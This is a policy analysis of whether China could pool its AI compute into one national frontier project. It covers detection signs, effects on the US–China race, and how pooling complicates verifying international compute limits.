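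Twenty sites with 50,000 H100s each would use 70 megawatts apiece. Satellites could find the buildings, but they would look like ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, used open sources to identify 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers. About half had been announced but were not yet operating. A test for membership in a national project that wrongly flagged 5 percent of these would produce about ten false alarms. The project could also move into existing buildings, so there would be no new construction to see.

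Images of a data center don't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. Estimates of power use can also be imprecise. According to FAS, the cooling equipment at xAI's first Colossus data center implied 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

Beijing could also try to hide the sites. Infrared images can reveal heat, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centers would be hard to find with the usual methods. A site with its own power plant wouldn't show up in grid records. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a project would need about five of them to power a million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

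Each of the twenty sites would be within that range, but more sites also mean more people who know the secret. If each site had a 10 percent chance of exposure in a year, and the chances were independent, outsiders would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that year. They still wouldn't know from finding one site that it belonged to a national project.

### Chip orders, tenders and trade records

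Customers who didn't get their chips would probably be the first to notice that the state was directing supply. If Huawei made 1.5 million Ascends in a year and sent 80 percent of them to one project, everyone else would share the remaining 300,000. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are shifting their spending from Nvidia chips to domestic ones, would notice within weeks. Investors might learn of the shortage from the companies' next quarterly results.

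A late delivery of AI chips is weak evidence of a pooled project on its own, because shortages could also explain it. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says domestic demand for the company's AI chips already exceeds what it can supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Stronger evidence would be one buyer receiving its chips on time while customers who had ordered earlier were still waiting.

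State chip purchases can show up in public records. C4ADS searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, which sellers had bundled into much larger contracts. The group published its findings more than seven months after the period ended. A frontier project would buy thousands of times as many chips, but officials could keep the purchases out of public records or have a telecom operator buy the chips for the national network.

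Trade records can reveal purchases that smugglers want to hide, because a shipment between two countries should appear in the statistics of both. Epoch AI compared public Chinese and Malaysian data on server trade and found a $3.2 billion gap between the totals. Part of the gap may have innocent causes, since two customs offices can differ in how they classify the same machine or treat goods that pass through a free-trade zone.

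Those totals show how much may be missing but not who received it. C4ADS instead traced individual shipments and found 50 diversions, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Neither method could easily distinguish one national project from many separate buyers. Trade records also can't show chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China, although they might show unusual imports of memory.

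Customs officers sometimes intercept a shipment in transit. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers declared as computer parts. Prosecutions come later. According to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, the charges in the Supermicro case came in March 2026, for shipments that allegedly took place in 2024 and 2025. With a delay like that, a project could complete a 100-day training run before outsiders learned where its chips came from.

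### Links, software and cloud prices

A split workload would be harder to spot because it could run in existing data centers over ordinary network connections. Dedicated links would be a stronger sign of a single run spread across several sites, but China is already building fast links between its computing hubs.

Announcements about these networks can cause false alarms. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes the Future Network Test Facility, which has no AI chips of its own, as an active distributed AI computing network.

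Traffic between the sites would be better evidence of a pooled project than the cables connecting them. In a synchronized training run, the sites exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, day and night, for weeks, whereas traffic from ordinary users tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Encryption would hide the contents but not necessarily this pattern. Telecom operators could see it, as could an intelligence service with access to their equipment, but independent researchers probably couldn't.

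Developers who worked on one model would also need compatible training software. Outsiders might see programmers from rival companies contributing to the same code, or job advertisements from several companies for the same system. They could easily mistake this for evidence of pooling, because Huawei wants all its customers to use its tools. Missing information about hardware isn't suspicious either, since Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models.

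If the project rented chips or took them out of the rental market, cloud prices would react fastest. If every 1 percent rise in price reduced demand by half a percent, withdrawing 10 percent of the chips for rent would raise prices by about 20 percent. But the American rule on overseas data centers could also raise prices by sending Chinese companies back to domestic clouds. Prices for chips that are good at training would be more informative than the average price, especially if they rose while H20s stayed cheap. If the state capped prices, customers would face waiting lists instead.

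### People, papers and releases

Scientists have detected a secret project before by noticing that its participants had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. Western physicists had begun withholding papers about two years earlier.

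CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* proposes a "watchboard" to monitor Chinese work on general AI, with lists of indicators and keywords. Such a system could count papers and track the employers listed on them. One researcher moving from Alibaba to DeepSeek would be ordinary. If ten senior researchers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot joined the same new institute within three months, it could be a commercial alliance, but a state project would become much more likely. Researchers might also join a project while still employed by their old companies, in which case their next papers wouldn't show the change.

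A fall in publications would be harder to interpret in 2026 than it was in 1942. Chinese companies already have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and the draft export rules give them a further reason. Releases could also slow because developers have lost access to chips, as Moonshot's might if it lost all its overseas compute.

Leaks could fill some of the gaps. Tech Buzz China examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems in detail. But public discussion in China can disappear quickly. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reports that after the American rule on overseas compute, a Shanghai investor circulated a post titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", which later vanished from the internet.

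Intelligence services may learn of a pooled project much earlier than the public. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, Buckley and Barnes cite foreign officials who described a team in China's spy ministry that helps companies obtain restricted chips. The campaign had been running for at least two years before these details became public. But evidence of smuggling doesn't show what the chips are for. Hannas and colleagues think the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

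### How two signs would change the odds

A sign is useful only if it is more likely to appear when there is a project than when there isn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × chance of the sign with a project / chance of the sign without one

For an illustrative calculation, suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent probability that a pooled project exists, which is odds of 1 to 19. The other numbers are also invented:

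1. Huawei delivers to one site on time while most other customers wait. The analyst thinks this has a 60 percent chance of happening with a project and 20 percent without one. The odds triple, and the probability rises to 14 percent.
2. Senior researchers from several rival companies join one institute. The analyst puts the chance of this at 40 percent with a project and 5 percent without one. The odds rise another eightfold, and the probability reaches 56 percent.

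The second step assumes that, whether or not there is a project, seeing one sign doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. But a chip shortage could cause both, because companies that can't get enough chips might lose researchers to the one that can. If the shortage raised the chance of seeing the second sign without a project from 5 to 15 percent, the final probability would be only 30 percent. If the analyst instead established that no researchers had moved, the probability would fall from 14 to 9 percent.

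Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a new military complex might hide an AI data center. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that Beijing would try to conceal it. Possible concealment is a reason to keep looking, but the lack of evidence doesn't support his theory.

*PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the United States could escalate needlessly if it overestimates China's ambitions and be caught off guard if it underestimates them. A 14 percent probability would be a poor basis for accusing Beijing, but it could easily justify buying satellite images. At the prices FAS gives, images of 100 square kilometers would cost from about $1,500 to tens of thousands of dollars.

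### What is visible in late 2026

Several of the signs are already present. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia, also described in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), would take as many Ascend 950DTs as Huawei is expected to make in half a year. One company buying so many training chips would be consistent with the state starting to direct supply. But an ambitious company that had lost access to Nvidia would do the same, and there is no public sign that the state gave DeepSeek priority.

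Other large clusters have clearer commercial explanations. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports that JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads will build a cluster of that size to train JD's models and rent capacity to other companies. The industry ministry wants more clusters this large, so giant construction sites will become more common whether or not Beijing pools compute for one project.

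Buckley and Barnes report high-level political coordination, with the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission directing the effort to close the gap in computing capacity with the United States. In January Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies. Both facts fit an effort to obtain and make more chips at least as well as a plan to give them to one developer. Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* describes the state organizing companies to build a system together. This shows that Beijing can create such an alliance, but the goal is computing in space, not training a frontier model.

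The strongest signs of a merger are missing. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to HeadTopics, while DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, so the two companies appear to be using separate hardware. No known site in China is close to 1.4 gigawatts either, though public data are too incomplete to rule one out. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because there was too little information.

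State tenders, cloud prices, researchers' moves, and trends in publications and releases have not been checked for signs of a pooled project, so those signs should not be counted as absent. The signs that have appeared are about as likely without a pooled project as with one, so they would barely change a 5 percent prior probability that one exists. A project that began in the autumn of 2026 with the state directing chip supply could show much the same signs for its first few months. The best early test would be who receives Huawei's 950DT chips in 2027, and whether DeepSeek gets its chips while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance wait.

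## What a pooled project would do to the US–China race

A pooled Chinese project could change American policy before American officials knew whether it existed. A leaked intelligence report or a huge building site might convince them that China had started one. They could respond by starting their own state project, trying to sabotage the Chinese one, or refusing to slow American development. Some of these responses would affect how much China gained from pooling.

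### A state project on each side

An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the biggest danger is that each government will mistake the other's oversight of AI companies for militarization. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Chinese analysts took this dispute, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will overrule a company once its AI matters enough. American analysts often conclude from China's state steering that Beijing has effectively nationalized its laboratories. The essay considers both readings incomplete and finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work.

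According to the Cairo Review, a Chinese breakthrough is among the events that could push Washington toward taking control of American AI laboratories. An American breakthrough could push Beijing the same way. A convincing report of a pooled Chinese project would therefore help the people in Washington who already want a state project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a congressional commission that has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, and argues that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. But that argument is about spying, so it would apply even if China had no pooled project.

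An American state project could also influence China. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, asked people during a two-week trip to China what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most didn't know, but one suggestion was that a prominent American state project would do it fastest, especially if its declared goal was American dominance. Evidence from informal conversations is thin, but this fits the Cairo Review's account.

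The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, was a partial test of whether an American project would provoke China into pooling its compute. It combines scientific data, supercomputers at national laboratories and automated experiments, and his government compared it to the Manhattan Project. Li (2025), who directs a technology institute at a state think tank in Beijing, responded in *America's Genesis Mission* but didn't call for a Chinese equivalent. He argued that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI, which advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and that relying on a central platform means underestimating how decentralized innovation is. A year later there is still no public sign of a pooled project in China. However, the Genesis Mission applies AI to science and doesn't merge the leading American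 AI laboratories, so it was a much weaker provocation than the one in Todd's notes.

The closest thing to evidence about how the United States would react comes from war games. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises at RAND in which participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for help. Participants often wanted to invest in the companies, give them access to classified data or relax energy rules. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive measures, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

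The participants mostly wanted to help private companies, which is far less than merging them. The scenario also made China look more dangerous than it could be on domestic chips. At the price DeepSeek is reportedly paying Huawei, half of the $200 billion would buy about 3.1 million H100e, more than three years of Huawei's current output.

If the United States copied China and pooled its own compute, China would lose most of what it had gained. At the end of 2025, a project with half of China's compute would have had more than half as much as OpenAI, but only 16 percent as much as a merger of the five leading American developers. Beijing therefore has good reason not to announce a national project, even if it wants one.

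### How far behind Chinese models are

Knowing how far behind China is now helps in judging whether pooling would speed it up. Estimates range from two months to about eight. Graylin, who has run technology businesses in both countries and thinks the idea of a race is mistaken, gives the shortest in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, gives the longest. CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, relays DeepSeek's own estimate, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports one from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

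| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | 2 to 3 months | Leading Chinese and American models |
| DeepSeek, relayed by CFR | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's V4 and the frontier |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average since January 2026 | The best downloadable models and the best closed ones |
| UK AISI, relayed by The Decoder | 4 to 7 months | Downloadable models and the frontier |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, from 4 to 14 | The best Chinese and American models |
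| CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the frontier |

Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate the gap. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January, its successor scored 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model and three months if measured from the July one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the gap six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers this last method, which seems the fairest.

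A gap in scores is also different from a gap in time. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, but that lead doesn't measure how long China would need to catch up. Epoch AI found that downloadable models trailed closed ones by 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out roughly eight months apart, yet Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months. Both figures can be right if closed models improved in sudden jumps.

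Estimates of the gap also depend on the test used. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". But in a test by UK AISI and CAISI of how far models get in turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 averaged 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind overall and suspected that it does better on benchmarks than in practice.

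All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the gap between laboratories is probably longer than the gap between releases. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but that OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. A reasonable estimate of the gap seems to be six or seven months for general ability and longer for difficult cyber work.

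### Whether concentration would close the gap

A rough calculation shows what pooling might be worth in time. The compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms. If that split still holds, then

months gained = 12 × ½ × log(increase in compute) / log(5)

Pooling five equal clusters at 80 percent efficiency would give a fourfold gain in compute, worth about five months, which is most of the current gap. But the gain comes only once, and the project would then have to expand as quickly as its American rivals to keep it.

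A pooled project could also lose its gain through slower research. If a merged team found a third fewer algorithmic improvements than the separate companies had, it would fall behind by about two months a year, and the benefit would be gone in two and a half years. Nobody knows whether research would slow that much, or at all.

Kimi K3 is evidence both for and against pooling compute. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, says a very talented small team made up for much of its shortage of compute. A state project might not have chosen that team. But thezvi attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and expects it to be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump. If he is right, Chinese labs will need much larger clusters to keep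 improving at this rate, which is an argument for pooling.

Having rival laboratories also protects China against a bad decision by any one of them. According to CFR, DeepSeek's V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model in April 2026, but only narrowly. Three months later, Kimi K3 appeared to be ahead. NDTV reports that Alibaba then said its own new model was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. If these companies had given up their chips to the national project and its training run had failed, China would have had no comparable model to fall back on.

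American reactions could set the project back more than any of this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely, so following them saves it about seven months. If fear of a national project led American companies and officials to close off three-quarters of that benefit, the loss would cancel the five months gained from pooling. They probably couldn't close off that much, since many ideas spread through published research and conversation.

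### A larger target

Pooling would also expose more of China's AI effort to a single attack. In *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after China steals Agent-2. The attacks do little immediate damage because engineers at the Tianwan site have closed its outside connections and separated its internal systems. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan, which some Party members had earlier discussed blockading or invading to remove the West's advantage in chips.

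The scenario's claim about network defense is plausible, since a project on one campus can cut itself off from the internet, while a training run spread over many sites needs fast links that someone could tap or disrupt. But concentrating the chips makes physical damage more dangerous. A project with one site could lose everything to a missile or a failed substation, while a project with twenty equal sites would lose 5 percent of its chips if one were destroyed. Merging research teams creates a similar risk, since a spy could learn the methods of every company that had joined.

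CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how the two governments might behave in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to reach it, when one has it, and when both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together, because AGI might not arrive at a clear moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. It also questions whether AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a government would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might be too expensive or fail.

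CNAS nevertheless advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, has said that the options to examine include military strikes on Chinese data centers, and that the risk of such strikes starting a general war should be examined too. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called striking data centers over what they might be used for in future "the height of recklessness". CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China. It finds that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but not its main goal.

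A government would be most tempted to attack if it believed that its rival was close to success, that success would be decisive, and that it couldn't get there first. RAND's exercises support the second condition. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about the same belief. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, they propose making American AI more resilient so that Washington can ride out a crisis instead of acting first. Graylin disputes that success would be decisive, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

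A pooled Chinese project might not meet these conditions. It would have about a quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2026, which would give Washington little reason to think it had to strike or lose. Beijing has more reason to be alarmed by the American developers. The danger would grow if officials couldn't tell how advanced the project was, so a secret project could be more dangerous than a visible one of the same size. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the risk comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives.

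### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to pace its progress so that safety work could keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination worldwide. Amodei accepted that the size of the lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down alone. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

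Opponents replied that China would catch up. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in a British magazine, made the same argument. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) said that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the gap could disappear much sooner than expected.

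This argument doesn't require a pooled project, since separate Chinese companies could catch up too. Pooling makes it stronger because Beijing could speed up its best project just as the American ones slowed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America has room to slow down, and the first objection it lists is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Parrack's case rests on an American compute advantage of about nine to one, which he expects to matter more as AI systems do more of the research and other work.

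Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, split equally among five developers, so that each has 1.8. A Chinese project with half of China's compute would have 0.5, so each American developer would lead it by 3.6 to 1. If a slowdown made an American developer leave half of its chips unused, it would still lead by 1.8 to 1. The developer would fall slightly behind only if China pooled all its compute without losing any efficiency, which isn't realistic. On these numbers, fear of pooling is a reason to limit how far a slowdown goes, but a weak reason to reject one.

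The result depends on chip controls continuing to work, which is Parrack's second objection. Importing three million H200s, the number that worried the Council on Foreign Relations, would nearly double China's stock. Amodei's demand for tighter controls is therefore consistent with his call to slow down. But that demand also makes the proposal look hostile in Beijing, where the commerce ministry dismissed it as a Cold War script. Chinese experts told Qi that both American camps want to contain China.

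ChinaTalk reaches a conclusion similar to Parrack's through a different argument. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would also wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Graylin adds that China already slows its own laboratories through heavy regulation and restrictions on their purchases of Nvidia chips.

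These arguments assume that China continues much as it is now, but an American slowdown could make pooling more attractive. If the slowdown cut the growth in training compute from fivefold to twofold a year, the target would grow 2.8 times instead of 11 times during the 18 months a national project took to assemble, and the project would have a much better chance of reaching it. But a slower American program might frighten Beijing less, which would give it less reason to try. American developers could speed up again if they saw a Chinese project forming, but one that split its work among existing data centers might be well under way before anyone recognized it.

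## What pooling means for international limits on compute

No agreement on a joint slowdown exists, and one would last only if each government could check that the other was keeping to it. Most detailed proposals would do this by limiting and monitoring AI chips, because inspectors can count them. Pooling would make this harder, since many owners who each obey a limit could together train a model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

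### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit the size of a training run, the size of a site, each company's compute, or a country's total number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify limits. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the loosest those above 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the proposals also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

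If the looser speed cap applied to each site, a site could have about 100,000 H100e, counted at 16-bit speed. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000, would comply. Running alone at 35 percent utilization, it would need more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten campuses of that size would also comply, and together they could finish the run in about 41 days if linking them cost no efficiency. (The agreement would have to specify the type of arithmetic as well. Counted at 8-bit speed, Horinger alone would exceed the cap.)

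A limit on each company has the same weakness, because companies can lend their chips to a common project without selling them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar trick called "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the size that providers must report. An agreement could treat all the companies in a joint project as one, but inspectors would have to prove that the companies were working together.

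A limit on the run itself still applies when the work is divided among sites, since the FLOP from all of them count toward it. But an inspector can't see the total at any single site. Suppose 20 sites trained one model with DiLoCo, in which each site works alone for many steps, and each did 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector at one of them would see a complete copy of the model training on that site's share of the text, which looks much like a legal run a twentieth the size of the limit. To find the violation, inspectors would have to visit many of the sites and compare their records.

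The agreement would also have to specify which computing counts toward the limit. A project with a split workload might do most of its computing in reinforcement learning and data generation, so a limit on pretraining alone would miss much of it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for the stages after pretraining.

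A country can't get around a limit on its total chips by pooling them, because moving chips between owners doesn't change the total. Such a limit would be hard to negotiate, though. A freeze at current levels would leave the United States with about seven times China's compute, and Washington is unlikely to accept equal totals. A limit on total chips would also restrict those used for video recommendations and customer service.

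### Breakout time

For a state that abandons a limit and has its chips ready,

breakout time = size of the run / (H100e × peak speed × utilization)

The table uses a 16-bit peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100e and 35 percent utilization.

| H100e available | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 days | 331 days | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 331 days |
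| 200,000 | 40 hours | 17 days | 165 days |
| 1,000,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |

Mixed chips and distant sites would lengthen these times. With a 20 percent loss, 200,000 H100e would need 207 days for the largest run. A state that hadn't already pooled its chips would also have to collect them and get its software working on them, which could easily take longer than the run.

Training times will also shrink as algorithms improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability fivefold a year, roughly what the AI Futures Project's figures imply, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year from now would produce a model as capable as 10²⁷ FLOP does today. Two hundred thousand H100e could complete that run in 33 days instead of 165. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that any limit would have to fall over time, and smaller hidden sites would become dangerous.

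A state could break out secretly, using chips it never declared, or openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips they had been watching. A complete register of chips would prevent only a secret breakout. An open breakout to 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least six months only if the country had no more than about 180,000 H100e in total. China will probably have 3.2 to 3.6 million at the end of 2026, and the United States has far more. Neither country will give up nearly all its chips, so an agreement would have to rely on the threat of the other side's response to deter an open breakout.

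### How complete a chip register must be

The same calculation shows how many chips a register could miss. If the two governments wanted a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP to take at least six months, China could have at most about 180,000 undeclared H100e, or 5 percent of its stock. For a full year, the maximum would be about 90,000, so the register would have to cover more than 97 percent of the stock. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even 10,000 undeclared H100e could complete a forbidden run in about a month.

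Current knowledge of China's chips falls far short of this. Estimates of smuggled compute alone range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a spread about seven times the six-month allowance. If Beijing declared the median estimate of 660,000 when the true number was 1.6 million, the undeclared 940,000 could complete the run in 35 days. If the true number was 290,000 and Beijing declared it honestly, American officials relying on the median might wrongly accuse China of hiding 370,000 H100e.

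These times assume that someone has already brought the smuggled chips together, but many of them appear to be in groups of a few hundred. A secret site with 200,000 H100s would need about 280 megawatts, while twenty sites with 10,000 each would need only 14 megawatts per site, which is close to the smallest size that satellites have reliably found. Pooling therefore makes a gap in the register more dangerous, because the missing chips could work on one project without all being in one place.

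Other countries' chips are hard to trace too. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the company that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (the count appears to be in H100 equivalents), but its catalog of large data centers gave the locations of only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but around a million would still be unaccounted for worldwide.

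### Counting chips and inspecting sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a register in which owners would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry after every sale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses further measures, such as having chipmakers report every transfer and build a unique physical identifier into each chip.

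This should work best for new chips from abroad, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced processors and memory. China's own production is harder to track. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's chip factories and would have to count working dies, not just wafers. If SMIC reported that 35 percent of Huawei's dies worked when the true share was 40 percent, one working die in eight would be missing from the register. At Huawei's 2026 output, that is enough for about 110,000 H100e a year. Inspectors could check the die count against the output of high-bandwidth memory, but half of Huawei's 2026 chips apparently don't use it.

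Mixed hardware makes compute harder to count because each make of chip needs its own conversion rate. An agreement that counted only arithmetic speed would also underestimate chips such as the H20, which would be useful for reinforcement learning.

Site inspections depend less on the make of chip, but they become expensive when the chips are dispersed. The draft treaty would put every declared cluster under continuous on-site verification, and monitoring would start at the equivalent of 16 H100s. That would cover a center with 200 old cards if each was a third as fast as an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of them probably have few or no AI chips, but inspectors would have to check.

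Inspectors could have a good chance of reaching a site used in a secret run without visiting every site. If China had 200 declared sites and used 20 of them for the run, inspectors who visited 20 sites chosen at random would have an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one that was taking part. Spreading the run over more sites would raise that chance, but inspectors would see a smaller part of the run at each one.

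### Monitoring power, networks and workloads

AI data centers use a lot of electricity at a steady rate. Utility records could reveal this, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. How much compute a site gets from its electricity also depends on its chips. Domestic chips use more power, so a site full of them is easier to find. But if its owner secretly replaced them with better Nvidia chips, its compute could double while its electricity use stayed the same.

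The obvious way to detect a training run spread over several sites is to monitor the traffic between them. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests having internet providers look for suspicious transfers, but warns that skilled adversaries might disguise them. In China the providers are mostly state-owned, so the government under inspection would supply the evidence. The draft treaty would also limit the speed of connections between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data center, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones.

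Low-communication training weakens both measures, because DiLoCo can run over a link of a few gigabits per second. A site that serves video needs such a link, though one that only sends text to users doesn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs if distributed training keeps improving.

Another option in *The Closing Window* is to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters. Training a trillion-parameter model with DiLoCo takes about 16 terabytes of memory at every site, so a lower cap would rule it out. But a project could split the model's layers across sites, as the engineers at Purple Mountain Laboratories do on a smaller scale. With the layers split evenly across four sites, each would need only about 4 terabytes. Those sites would have to exchange data at every training step, so a memory cap would be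 most useful together with network monitoring.

Workload records could show what the chips had computed. A developer would keep a log of each run, and inspectors would repeat a randomly chosen part to see whether they got the same result. Mixed hardware is a serious problem because different makes of chip round their sums differently. Inspectors would have to use the same makes as the developer or accept small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit. Because a run could be dispersed, inspectors would also have to check whether logs from different sites described parts of the same model.

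Safeguards built into chips would require fewer visits. For example, a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license, or its software could detect that someone had connected it to an unauthorized cluster. Once installed, these safeguards would work wherever the chip went. But older chips may lack the necessary security, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* warns that owners might have to modify or retire them. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to update.

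Each government would also have to trust safeguards built by the other's companies. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and American officials would be very unlikely to accept Huawei's assurance that its safeguards worked. As one solution, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a small group of experts from each country work on verification under tight security, so that chip designs don't leak.

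Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about controlling chips that inspectors already know about, and consider hidden chips the weakest point. They assess only technical feasibility, not how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, and they acknowledge that disputes over sovereignty could stop an agreement before technical limits did.

### One counterpart with a ready project

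In some ways, a pooled Chinese project would make an agreement easier to enforce. The draft treaty would require countries to gather their chips in monitored facilities, and a campus with a million H100e would already hold many of China's chips. Inspectors could watch all the chips there in one place, and in an emergency the operator could cut the power to all of them at once.

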